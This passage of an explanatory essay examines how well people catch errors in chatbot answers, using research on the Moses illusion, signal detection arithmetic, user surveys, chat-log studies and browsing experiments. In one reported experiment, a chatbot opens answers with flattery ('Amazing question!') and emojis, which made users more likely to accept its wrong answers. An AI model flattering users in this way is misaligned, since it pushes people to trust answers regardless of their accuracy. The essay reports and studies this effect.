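Warnings alone don't seem to help much. Erickson and Mattson warned their participants, as did Speckmann and Unkelbach, who also included a reminder among the options for every question. Participants still missed around half the errors.

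Caring about the result helps a little. Speckmann and Unkelbach paid some students 30 cents for each right answer and deducted 30 cents for each wrong one, up to a total of €12. These students fell for 40% of the distorted questions, compared with 48% for students with no money at stake. The researchers needed about 300 people to detect this difference. The number of right answers on the whole quiz did not rise significantly.

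People do better when they take more time. In Beucler and colleagues' experiment, people had five seconds to answer each question, then saw it again and could think for as long as they liked. The share of distorted questions they handled correctly rose from 20.4% to 35.9%. Reconsidering was also fairly safe, because people corrected a wrong first answer on about 17% of the distorted questions and changed a right one to a wrong one on only about 1%. But on 63% they were wrong both times. On average, 46% of each person's correct final answers had already been correct under time pressure.

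Expertise also helps, but it doesn't prevent every mistake. In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) asked graduate students in biology and history to look out for errors in questions from both fields, such as "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" (They were searching for gold.) The students missed fewer errors in their own subject and were less likely to repeat them later. They still missed some, even when the errors were in bold and underlined, so they can't simply have skipped over the words.

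The most encouraging evidence comes from Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020), who found in *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth* that repetition did not make false statements more believable to people who had judged their accuracy on first reading. Arcos and colleagues point out that this research used facts people generally knew already, which fits their own finding that judging the truth of unfamiliar statements did not dependably protect people. Asking "is that right?" at each claim on first reading, and not only at the end, is therefore a good habit for people with partial knowledge.

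Making text harder to read can reduce the Moses illusion too. In *The Moses illusion*, Song and Schwarz propose that ease of reading affects how carefully people process a question. The finding is a reason to slow down when a chatbot's answer reads very smoothly.

The objection is right that the percentages don't carry over to checking AI answers. Researchers chose errors they expected people to miss, and put most of them in the background of a question. Someone who directly checks the one claim they asked about should do better than 50%, as Erickson and Mattson's participants did with true-or-false statements.

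However, the experiments were easier than real checking in one way, because half of Speckmann and Unkelbach's questions contained an error, while a good chatbot makes errors far less often. Bottoms and colleagues found that people catch errors more often when errors are more common. A user who has just read thirty correct answers has had little reason to stay alert for a mistake in the thirty-first.

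## How much an accepted answer is worth

Someone who accepts that thirty-first answer can't be certain it is correct, but they can estimate how likely it is to be correct from three numbers. Base accuracy, *p*, is the share of the AI's answers to this kind of question that are correct before anyone checks them. The hit rate, *h*, is the share of correct answers that the person accepts, and the false-acceptance rate, *f*, is the share of wrong answers that they accept.

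### Accepted and rejected answers

Suppose an AI gets 90% of film questions right, and someone who knows films well accepts 95% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. (Those two rates are assumptions, chosen to describe a good checker.) Out of 1,000 answers, 900 are right, and the person accepts 855 of them. The other 100 are wrong, and the person accepts 20. So 855 of the 875 accepted answers, or 97.7%, are right. In general,

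P(right | accepted) = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The same person rejects 45 right answers and 80 wrong ones, so 45 of the 125 rejected answers, or 36%, are right. The formula is

P(right | rejected) = *p*(1 − *h*) / (*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

Before checking, the odds that an answer is right are 9 to 1. Accepting it multiplies the odds by *h*/*f*, which is 4.75 here, and rejecting it multiplies them by (1 − *h*)/(1 − *f*), which is 1/16. If *h* and *f* are equal, both multipliers are 1, and the person learns nothing by checking.

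The good checker's judgment is worth very different amounts depending on how accurate the AI is to begin with:

| Base accuracy | Chance that an accepted answer is right | Chance that a rejected answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 82.6% | 6% |
| 90% | 97.7% | 36% |
| 99% | 99.8% | 86% |

The first row roughly matches the obscure film questions used by Marcoccia and colleagues, where even a good checker would be wrong about most of the answers they accepted. In the last row, the same checker is usually wrong when they reject an answer. This is true whenever base accuracy is above about 94%, so at that level they should check a rejected answer again before discarding it.

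The share of a checker's verdicts that are correct hides most of this. At 90% base accuracy, the good checker gives the correct verdict on 93.5% of answers, but a person who accepts every answer without reading it would score 90%, as Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Justified or Just Convincing?*. They therefore give right and wrong answers equal weight when they measure checking.

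### Shaw and Nave's experiments

To use the formulas, a person needs some idea of their own *h* and *f*. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School measured something close to both in three experiments, reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

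Participants typed answers to seven such puzzles, and most of them could choose to chat with an AI assistant, GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation. The combined analysis, which includes a small online repeat of the first experiment, covers 1,372 people and 9,593 puzzle attempts.

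In Study 1, which had 359 participants, people without the AI got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with access to it got 71.0% right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% right when it was set to give wrong ones, although they opened the chat on only a little over half of the puzzles. When they opened it, they followed 92.7% of the correct advice and 79.8% of the wrong advice.

The AI also made people more confident. Their average confidence was 77.0% with it and 65.3% without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

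Study 2 gave about half of its 485 participants only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Everyone worked on one randomly chosen puzzle without the AI, and the deadline cut the share of right answers on that puzzle from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the deadline, people who used the AI on at least two puzzles got 71.3% right when the AI was right and 12.1% right when it was wrong. The 71.3% is well above the 46.9% that people got alone with unlimited time.

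In Study 3, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% for the others, and followed slightly more of the right advice. Without the AI, they got 64.2% of answers right, compared with 42.4% for the others, so they were probably thinking harder in general. Because they got both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't show which of the two helped.

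Participants in Study 3 also rated their confidence after each answer. They were about as confident when the AI had been wrong as when it had been right. But each extra 10 points of confidence went with 22% higher odds that their answer was right.

Some people were much easier to mislead than others. In Study 1, people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following wrong advice, while people who scored one standard deviation higher on a two-minute reasoning test had about a quarter of the odds. In Study 2, only trust predicted who followed the AI. Across all the experiments, though, people who did well on the reasoning test or enjoyed effortful thinking resisted wrong advice more.

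Putting the rates from each experiment into the formulas, with a base accuracy of 90%, gives the following:

| Condition | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Accepted answer is right | Rejected answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 91.3% | 76% |
| Study 2, no deadline | 80.3% | 74.6% | 90.6% | 87% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | 89.4% | 91% |
| Study 3, no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 90.8% | 85% |
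| Study 3, reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 93.5% | 62% |
| The good checker (assumed) | 95% | 20% | 97.7% | 36% |

At the rates from Study 1, someone who accepts an answer should be 91.3% sure of it, up from 90% before checking, so checking has gained them almost nothing. An answer they reject is still right about 76% of the time. Judging by the figures for the 30-second condition, checking may not help people in a hurry, though Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the deadline changed how well people told right advice from wrong.

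The good checker gains mainly from rejecting more wrong answers. Their hit rate is only about two points higher than Study 1's, but their false-acceptance rate is a quarter as high.

### Following advice and recognising facts

These rates are only indirect evidence about recognition checks on facts. Participants could have caught wrong answers to the bat-and-ball puzzle with arithmetic, without remembering anything. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the total is $1.20, not the $1.10 given in the puzzle. The 79.8% therefore depends partly on whether they bothered to try. But a person who has never known when Paraguay introduced the guaraní can't catch a wrong date from memory, however hard they try.

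The AI's wrong answers were also the ones people tend to give on their own. Someone who had already settled on 10 cents, opened the chat and read "10 cents" would count as following the AI, although they would have made the same mistake without it. Shaw and Nave call their finding "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer without evaluating it. That probably happened often, but we can't tell how often from the rate at which people followed wrong advice, because that rate would also count people who already had the same answer and people who tried to check the AI's answer but missed the error.

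Shaw acknowledges in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* that structured puzzles demonstrate the phenomenon cleanly but don't show how people use AI in everyday life.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to recognition checks, because it used factual questions and the models' own mistakes. In one experiment, 42 people each read 40 trivia questions with an AI's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They were told not to look anything up. If you picked one right answer and one wrong answer at random, people would have given the right one the higher estimate about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's internal confidence, which people couldn't see, would have been higher for the right answer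 78% of the time.

In related experiments, participants also answered multiple-choice exam questions after reading the AI's answer. They chose the same option as the AI 82% of the time. The AI was right on 39% of the questions where they chose a different option. Since it was right on about half of the questions overall, people accepted roughly 86% of its right answers and 78% of its wrong ones. Those rates are close to those for the puzzles, though the task was quite different.

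People were therefore slightly better than chance at picking which answers to doubt. But the answers they chose instead were right only 33% of the time, so they would have scored higher by keeping the AI's. Someone who doubts the AI may do best to suspend judgment rather than choose another answer. The participants mostly lacked specialised knowledge of the subjects, and people with partial knowledge should do better.

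Few people know their own rates. They could record whether they accepted each answer and later look up every one, but with an accurate AI this takes a long time, because a hundred answers at 90% base accuracy include only about ten wrong ones. Someone who accepted two of those ten would estimate *f* at 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 56%.

### Telling right from wrong, and being cautious

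Anyone can lower their false-acceptance rate by rejecting more answers, but they will reject more right answers too. Signal detection theory separates this caution from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The theory applies to any judgment people make from noisy evidence, such as whether they have seen a face before, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

In its simplest version, every candidate answer produces some feeling of rightness. The feeling is stronger on average for right answers, but it varies from one answer to the next along a bell curve, with the same spread for right and wrong answers. The person accepts an answer when the feeling is stronger than some cutoff. The distance between the two averages, counted in standard deviations, is called *d*′ ("d-prime"). A course handout, University of Birmingham's *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the formula

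*d*′ = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones has a *d*′ of 0, whatever their cutoff.

For Study 1 of the puzzle experiments, *d*′ comes to about 0.6, and for the good checker about 2.5. In Study 3, it was 0.3 without the reward and feedback and 1.2 with them, so those participants had become better at telling good advice from bad, and weren't merely more suspicious. Muter's students, judging ordinary surnames in 1984, reached about 0.9. (These values are rough, because they come from averages over many people.)

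With a *d*′ of 1 and a base accuracy of 90%, the cutoff has these effects:

| Cutoff | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answer is right | Rejected answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 84% | 50% | 93.8% | 74% |
| Halfway between the averages | 69% | 31% | 95.3% | 80% |
| Strict | 50% | 16% | 96.6% | 84% |

A stricter person can trust the answers they accept more, but they also reject half of the right answers. That may be worthwhile when checking a medicine dose, but it is probably a waste of time for a film title.

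AI systems face the same trade-off when they use their own confidence to decide which answers to withhold. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which a model has to discard more than half of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. It loses so many because the odds that an answer is right must rise from 3:1 to 19:1, so the model must be more than six times as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one.

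### Asking for several candidates

Choosing between two candidates is easier than judging one. With a *d*′ of 1, a person who judges a single answer and puts the cutoff halfway is correct 69% of the time. If they see a right answer and a wrong one together and pick whichever feels more right, they are correct 76% of the time.

The two results differ because the halfway cutoff is only half a standard deviation from the average feeling for a right answer, while the feelings for two compared answers are a full standard deviation apart on average. The gap between those feelings also varies more than either feeling does, because both contribute to it. Its spread is √2, or about 1.41. Dividing 1 by 1.41 gives 0.71 standard deviations, which corresponds to 76%.

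Langley (2006), in *d' is not appropriate for contrasting yes-no and forced-choice recognition*, cautions that the predicted advantage sometimes fails to appear outside simple detection tasks, so the 76% is a prediction from the model. Choosing between two answers also prevents a person inclined to say yes to everything from accepting both. UNSW's *Alternative designs*, a tutorial on perception experiments, describes this kind of choice as less open to bias on the observer's part.

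Someone who half remembers a film could ask a chatbot for three titles that fit the description instead of one. If it lists *Memento*, *Insomnia* and *The Machinist*, they can compare all three with what they remember, and may notice that only *Memento* has the tattoos.

The advice has a serious limit, because the 76% applies only when one of the two candidates is right. If both are wrong, a person who feels they must choose will choose a wrong answer. They need to be able to say "none of these", but then each extra candidate is another chance for a wrong answer to feel right. At the halfway cutoff, a person accepts a single wrong answer 31% of the time. If the feelings about each answer are independent, at least one of two wrong answers will pass 52% of the time, and at least one of three 67% of the time. So it makes sense to pick the best candidate first and then judge it separately, with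 a stricter cutoff than for a single answer.

People can also lose accuracy by ignoring which answer the AI preferred. Suppose its first choice is right 60% of the time, and one of its first two choices is right 75% of the time. Someone with a *d*′ of 1 who picks by feeling alone will choose correctly 76% of the time when the right answer is one of the two. That makes them right 57% of the time overall, which is worse than always taking the AI's first choice. If they switch to the second only when it feels clearly better, they can reach about 63%. Asking for more candidates is most useful when the AI often lists the right answer but doesn't put it first, and when the person knows something that the AI's ranking doesn't reflect.

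### When the person and the AI share a mistake

The calculations so far have used the same false-acceptance rate for every wrong answer, but the rate is likely to be highest for mistakes that the person has also learned. Many people remember Darth Vader saying "Luke, I am your father", but the line in the film is "No, I am your father". They have heard the misquotation in parodies and conversation, and an AI could learn it from text that repeats it. If the AI then gives the misquotation, nearly everyone will recognise it.

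That example is famous enough for a good chatbot to have learned the correction too. A wrong release date that a dozen websites have copied from each other may have no correction anywhere. Writing down an answer first wouldn't help in either case, because the person would write down the same mistake. They would then take the agreement as confirmation, although both answers came from one source.

Suppose the good checker accepts 80% of the mistakes they share with the AI, and still accepts only 20% of the rest. If half of the AI's mistakes are shared, *f* is 50% overall, and an accepted answer is right 94.5% of the time instead of 97.7%. If all of them are shared, an accepted answer is right 91.4% of the time, and the good checker does barely better than the participants in Study 1.

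There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) reproduces results from Hagendorff and colleagues, who gave 150 puzzles with tempting wrong answers to people and to several language models. People gave the tempting answer 55% of the time, a version of GPT-3 gave it 80% of the time, and ChatGPT-4 never did. People and an early model made the same kind of mistake, which later models learned to avoid. But unlike the price of the ball, a release date is not something a model can work out when its sources have it wrong.

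More accurate AI may also make mistakes that are harder to catch. Zhu and colleagues compared seven models on five sets of mathematical and factual questions and found that raters tended to be worse at judging the more accurate models' answers, mainly because they missed more of the wrong ones. The researchers also followed two small models through training. For one model, raters had accepted some wrong answers to school arithmetic problems when they saw the answer alone. After reading the model's reasoning, raters caught 72% of these at an earlier stage of training. They caught 60% after the next stage, preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better-rated one.

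The raters in those comparisons were AI models. Zhu and colleagues compared the models' judgments with those of 19 students on answers to competition mathematics problems and found moderate agreement. People might not show the same pattern on questions of fact.

If a more accurate model's mistakes are harder to spot, accepted answers will improve less than one might expect. Suppose a new model raises base accuracy from 90% to 97%, but the good checker now accepts 60% of its wrong answers instead of 20%. An accepted answer is then right 98.1% of the time, up from 97.7%. The chance that a rejected answer is right rises much more, from 36% to 80%, so a person who learned to trust their doubts about the old model will usually be mistaken when they doubt an answer from the new one.

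## When users look further, and what it gains them

People who doubt an answer, or who have accepted one and are about to act on it, can look it up. For *Memento*, this takes half a minute with a film database. It is hard to tell how often people do this, because their own reports depend on who asks and how, and chat logs don't record what they do outside the chat.

### What people say about checking

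In May 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026, *When Should I Trust This?*) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Only 39 said they never checked its answers, and only 14 said they always did. The other 947 said they checked some of the time.

The 187 users in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* were much more divided. Of these, 38% said they always checked, compared with 1.4% in the other survey. Another 51% said they checked selectively, and 11% said they never did.

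Much of this gap probably comes from differences in the survey questions. Warren and colleagues asked people to rate, from "never" to "always", how often they used each of seven ways of checking, including searching online, reading the AI's sources, asking an expert and asking the AI how confident it was. Hardly anyone always does all seven, so a person who looks up every answer online but never consults an expert may not have counted as always checking. The other survey was about checking in general, and people could explain their habits in their own words.

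The samples differed too. Warren and colleagues used a commercial panel selected to resemble American adults in age, gender, race and education. The other researchers recruited mostly Germans and Swiss through their university, LinkedIn and e-mail, and about a quarter were students, who have essays to write. These researchers also showed participants an example of an AI making something up. One participant responded, "Damn, now I have even less trust." Such an example could easily remind people to check.

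Some participants who said they always checked also admitted relying on AI summaries without question. Surveys of workers suggest even less checking. *Calibrated Trust* cites one by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

The two surveys agree better on what prompts people to check. About 39% of Warren's respondents said they checked when the subject was important, and a quarter of the other group said it depended on how a mistake would affect them. Of Warren's respondents, 52% also said they checked before passing information on to others. But 19% said they had received no false answers in the past month, and respondents could only report the ones they had noticed.

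### What chat logs show

Chat logs don't depend on what people choose to report. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 489,283 AI answers and the user's next message after each. The conversations came from two public collections, one of chats that people had shared online and one of ChatGPT chats recorded with users' consent. An AI model labelled a reply as checking if the user asked for evidence or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?", and as challenging if the user disputed the answer or offered a correction.

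Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the replies that engaged with a claim or recommendation. Among all replies, including those that changed the subject, the share was about 22%.

Neither figure measures how often people make external checks. Someone who asks "Are you sure?" is asking the same system again. Someone who looks up *Memento* in a film database, finds that the chatbot was right and then asks it who directed the film would count as accepting the answer, with no record of the check. The analysis also leaves out the last answer in each conversation, because no reply follows it, and that may be the answer the person looks up elsewhere.

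The labels are also imperfect. One person reviewed a sample and agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" ones, but nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model missed.

In the logs, the amount of questioning varied widely between conversations. Among conversations with at least five relevant replies, the most sceptical tenth had a check or challenge in more than 70% of those replies. These sceptical conversations were more common when people wanted technical help than when they wanted help with writing, perhaps because code that fails to run gives users a clear reason to object.

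People who had just challenged one answer challenged the next 34.6% of the time, compared with 10.1% for people who had just accepted one. When Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of the replies within each conversation, about three-quarters of the difference remained. Most of the difference therefore comes from some conversations having more challenges throughout, whether because of the user, the subject or the quality of the answers, rather than from people becoming more alert after catching a mistake.

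An answer's wording poorly predicted whether the user would question it. A statistical model that used features such as hedges, links and mentions of experts scored 0.55 at predicting the next reply, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

Many answers also gave users nothing to follow up. About 32% appeared to invoke research, reports or experts, but only 1.3% contained a written-out web address. A manual check suggested that about a third of those apparent references were misidentified, and the saved records may omit some links that users saw on screen. Even so, answers that mention experts often leave users to find those experts themselves.

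### An experiment that tracked people's browsing

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded which pages people opened outside the chat. They asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animal was the first to show that it recognised itself in a mirror. Each question appeared with a chatbot's answer. Three of the six answers were right and three were wrong, and which ones were wrong varied at random from person to person.

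People could send the chatbot further messages, click a button for a Google search or use anything else they liked. A browser extension recorded the addresses of the pages they visited, but not what they read there.

Eighty-two people visited at least one ordinary website (anything other than a chatbot or AI search summary) on every question, 63 never visited one, and 54 did so on only some questions. In the researchers' statistical model, differences between people accounted for about 90% of the variation that trust and the other measured factors did not explain, and differences between questions accounted for almost none.

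Many participants said afterwards that they looked further when an answer sounded wrong. But participants were about as likely to visit a website when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference. They had little knowledge to check the answers against, since they rated their familiarity with the topics at about 2 out of 7.

They also almost never used the chatbot's own links, and nearly always ran their own search when they looked further. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give its sources, but those links accounted for only 1% of the visits to ordinary websites, or roughly 20 visits for 1,194 answers.

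The participants probably looked further more often than they would have at home. The search button was in front of them, and they knew they were being tracked. Most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension, so the 199 who stayed may have been unusually conscientious.

### Trust, warmth and accuracy

People who trusted chatbots more looked elsewhere less and tended to go back to the chatbot when they wanted to know more. With each standard deviation increase in trust, the odds of visiting an ordinary website on a given question were about one-fifteenth as high, and the odds of sending the chatbot another message were nearly three times as high.

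Yazan and colleagues measured this trust after the six questions, though they treat it as an attitude that people brought with them. Someone who had looked up the answers and found half of them wrong would have had good reason to report less trust. The correlation may therefore arise partly because checking lowered trust.

The next table shows how several factors correlated with accuracy. Each number is what the odds of a right answer are multiplied by when that factor rises by one standard deviation and the others are held constant. A number above 1 means people did better when the factor was higher.

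| Factor | When the chatbot was right | When the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Feeling familiar with the topic | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Thinking the question was hard for a chatbot | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Knowing AI terms such as "token" | 0.9 (could be chance) | 1.5 |
| Visiting more AI pages | 1.7 | 1.1 (could be chance) |
| Visiting more ordinary websites | 0.9 (could be chance) | 1.1 (could be chance) |

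People who trusted the chatbot more did better when its answer was right and worse when it was wrong. The same was true of people who felt more familiar with the topic, and their greater tendency to accept wrong answers is more worrying for recognition checks. People rated their familiarity after reading the chatbot's answer, so the answer may have made the topic feel familiar. Those who knew more AI terms caught more wrong answers but looked further no more often than others. They may have been better at judging what they found, or better informed in general.

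The researchers randomized only two factors, the chatbot's accuracy and its manner. Half of the participants got a neutral chatbot, and the other half got a warm one that gave the same facts but opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. When the chatbot's answer was wrong, people with the warm version had about twice the odds of choosing it as people with the neutral one.

Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth matters particularly when the chatbot is wrong, because the effect was statistically significant only then. But the estimate for right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed significance, so warmth may make people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it is right or wrong. Warmth did not change how often they looked further. It also did not clearly lower their accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong, perhaps because some people who resisted its answer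 chose another wrong option.

People who visited more AI pages, such as other chatbots and search summaries, got more questions right overall, so the researchers suggest that asking another AI may be a good way to check an answer. Their follow-up analysis gives a reason to doubt this. People who generally visited more AI pages were more accurate, but the same person did no better on questions where they visited more than usual. If the visits themselves had helped, people would probably have done better on those questions. The more accurate people may have differed in some other way, such as being more practised at searching.

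A real benefit from looking further could also be hidden, because people may look further when a question is hard, and hard questions have lower scores. This applies to ordinary websites too, whose use showed no relation to accuracy in any of the analyses.

The questions were also unusually hard to answer by searching the web, and people would have done better looking up something ordinary, such as the date of a film. The researchers chose questions on which sources conflict, and took the wrong options from common misleading search results. One question was which country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The researchers acknowledge that Estonia made it a legal right in 2000, but they count France in 2009 as correct because of how the question was worded.

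### Using the candidate answer as a search term

Even an unreliable answer can make an external check much easier, because it gives people something to search for. A film database lists films by title, which the person who half remembered *Memento* didn't have. Once the chatbot has suggested the title, they can open the film's page, read the plot and look at the pictures. These details may bring back far more than the title alone did, much as Muter's students recognised Cooper once they saw his first names and his novel.

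This works well when the page can show that the suggested answer is wrong. If the chatbot had suggested *Insomnia*, the page would have described a detective in Alaska, and the person would have known at once that it was the wrong film.

Searching for a suggested answer works less well when the answer is wrong but the search turns up true statements that seem to support it. In the mirror question, the chatbot's wrong answer was that Asian elephants were the first non-primates to recognise themselves. Anyone who searches for elephants and mirrors will find a real study from 2006 in which an elephant did so, but that result doesn't show that bottlenose dolphins had done it in 2001. To find the dolphins, the person has to search for the question without mentioning elephants.

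The same goes for dates. If a chatbot says Paraguay introduced the guaraní in 1953, a search for "guaraní introduced 1953" favours pages that contain 1953 for any reason. Searching for "when did Paraguay introduce the guaraní" leaves the date open, so a page that gives 1953 is stronger evidence for the chatbot's answer.

Searching can even make people worse at spotting falsehoods. Yazan and colleagues describe five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024) in which searching online to evaluate news articles made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading ones as true. People with lower digital literacy were especially likely to come across unreliable results. One plausible explanation is that people searched with words from the article and found other pages that repeated the story.

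False news is an unfavourable case, because a reference work is unlikely to have an entry on a made-up story. Searching seems to have helped in Kim and colleagues' (2024) experiment with medical questions, which Yazan and colleagues also describe. People who used web search agreed with the AI less blindly and became more accurate. But people with the AI searched less than people without it and got fewer questions right overall.

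*To Believe or Not To Believe* found that reading an AI's explanation is a weaker check than reading a source. Si and colleagues (2024) got a similar result when they compared ChatGPT's explanations with passages from Wikipedia. People who read the explanations worked faster and were about as accurate overall, but did worse when the explanation was wrong. A Wikipedia passage can also be wrong, but it is less likely to contain the same mistake as the answer the person is checking.

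### Links and confidence labels

Chatbots often display sources, and some researchers want them to display their confidence too. Warren and colleagues tested both with 5,151 American AI users. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and it came with a confidence label, a percentage, icons for its sources, some combination of these, or none of them.

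The wrong answers contained serious errors. One answer recommended watering a snake plant every day, although its soil should dry out between waterings. Another multiplied a force by a mass instead of dividing. The third gave the starting dose of the drug as 500 mg twice a day, five times the correct amount.

People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. On a five-point scale, they rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average and wrong ones at 3.63. These ratings score about 55% on the measure from the previous section, where people scored 59% with trivia answers and guessing would score 50%.

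The confidence labels influenced people's ratings about as much as whether the answers were correct. People rated answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 and those marked as low confidence at 3.62, even though the researchers had assigned the labels without regard to correctness. Such labels help only if the system's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. Otherwise, they can mislead people about as easily as they can help them.

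The type of label made little difference, and its effect on trust disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People saw only a screenshot and couldn't open a source, so the experiment shows how labels affect first impressions but not whether they lead anyone to check.

Confidence labels might well make users less likely to check. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight young users about what a chatbot's confidence meant to them. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right. One would let a high-confidence label replace an external check, because she thought it meant the AI had already double-checked: "So I wouldn't need to do that."

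People can also treat links as proof without opening them. In another experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025), which Warren and colleagues summarise, sources made people more confident in their answers and made the AI seem more credible. People who checked the sources became better at telling when they could rely on the AI, although they still accepted some wrong answers. Those who only noticed the sources became more confident without this improvement.

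Several of the people Warren interviewed wanted to see the passage that supported a claim, not only a link. That would save effort and help readers check the elephant claim. A reader who sees the claim beside the passage has a fair chance of noticing that the passage supports only that an elephant recognised itself in 2006, not that it was the first to do so.

### Asking a second AI

Asking another chatbot takes only a few seconds. Its value depends on whether the two make the same mistakes.

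Suppose two AIs are each right 90% of the time, and someone asks both the same 1,000 questions without showing either one the other's answers. If their mistakes are independent, both will be right on 810 questions and both wrong on 10. They won't always agree when both are wrong, so suppose they give the same wrong answer on 3 of the 10. Their answers then match on 813 questions, and on 810 of those, or 99.6%, the shared answer is right.

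Now suppose the two AIs learned from many of the same pages. Of the 100 questions the first gets wrong, the second repeats the mistake on 60, gives the right answer on 30 and makes some other mistake on 10. Since the second is also right on 900 questions overall, both are right on 870. They agree on 930 questions, so their matching answers are right 93.5% of the time. The person started at 90%, so most of the benefit has gone.

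Both sets of numbers are assumptions, and there is little direct evidence on which is closer to the truth. How Yazan and colleagues found their questions offers some hints. They began with a public collection in which people compare two search-enabled AIs, and looked for questions that both had answered badly. They found some, so different systems do fail on the same questions. But by the time of the experiment, newer models could answer most of these, and the researchers had to write five of their six questions themselves.

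They found that chatbots and AI search summaries made mistakes on these questions for the same reasons, mainly conflicting sources or easily missed details in the wording. Their mistakes sometimes differed, though. On the mirror question, chatbots tended to say elephants, while search summaries sometimes said magpies, so someone who got both answers would at least have known that something was wrong. On the question about plant diversity in South America, a Wikipedia page ranked Venezuela above Colombia, contrary to the most recent figures, so several systems could easily have given the same wrong answer.

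The results in the accuracy table also fit the idea that AIs share mistakes. Visiting more AI pages was associated with higher accuracy when the chatbot was right, but not clearly so when it was wrong, which is when people needed help. The researchers didn't record what the other AIs said, so we can't tell whether those AIs repeated the chatbot's mistake.

Disagreement between two AIs is more useful than agreement. In the example with shared mistakes, the first AI is right in only 30 of the 70 cases where the two differ, so someone who gets two different answers should check a source rather than pick the one that sounds better. When the AIs agree, it helps to check where each got its answer, since two links to the same page are one piece of evidence.

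### When to look further

Yazan and colleagues cite a study of real chats in which 88% of messages in information-seeking tasks contained a claim worth checking. Nobody can look up every claim, so people need a way to choose which ones to check.

Let *q* be the chance that an accepted answer is wrong, *S* what it would cost to act on a wrong answer, *C* the cost of checking, and *r* the share of wrong answers that the check would catch. Looking further is worthwhile when

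*q* × *r* × *S* > *C*

For example, the person who recognised *Memento* wants to buy the film for the friend who saw it with them. If it is the wrong film, they will lose about £20 in money and trouble. Looking at the film's page takes 30 seconds, which costs 12.5p if they value their time at £15 an hour, and would catch perhaps 95% of mistakes. Suppose they are as good at recognising films as the good checker in the previous section, so that the acceptance formula gives them a 97.7% chance of being right, and *q* is 2.3%. On average the check saves them

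0.023 × 0.95 × £20 = 44p

Users should check the answer, even though they are almost certainly right. But if they only wanted to stop wondering what the film was called, a mistake might cost them the equivalent of £1. Checking would then save them about 2p on average, and they could reasonably skip it.

Dividing *C* by *q* × *r* gives the point at which a check starts to pay:

| Who is checking, and how | Chance the answer is wrong | Share of mistakes caught | Look further if a mistake would cost more than |
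|---|---|---|---|
| Good checker, film database | 2.3% | 95% | £5.70 |
| Good checker, second AI with shared mistakes | 2.3% | 40% | £13.60 |
| Checker from Shaw and Nave's first study, film database | 8.7% | 95% | £1.50 |

The second row is based on the assumption that using a second AI takes as long as using the database. It also makes the second AI look slightly better than it is, because if the two answers disagreed, the person would still have to find out which was right.

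The formula leaves out the harm a bad check can do. In Aslett's experiments, searching made people more likely to believe false articles, and a misleading page could also lead someone to reject a right answer. For the good checker, right answers outnumber wrong ones by more than 40 to 1. If the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, a check that wrongly overturned 3 in every 100 right answers would do more harm than good. So someone who is already very likely to be right is better off not checking unless the source is reliable.

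The hardest number to estimate is *q*. People who knew little about the subject beforehand should set *q* to the AI's error rate for that kind of question, and shouldn't lower it because they found the answer convincing. The researchers in the think-aloud study tended to do the reverse, checking summaries of papers they knew and accepting summaries of papers they didn't.

When the stakes are high, the exact value of *q* hardly matters. Someone who reads that a drug's starting dose is 500 mg should check with a pharmacist, whether they put the chance of a mistake at 10% or 1%. If nobody is available to ask, they can put off the decision.

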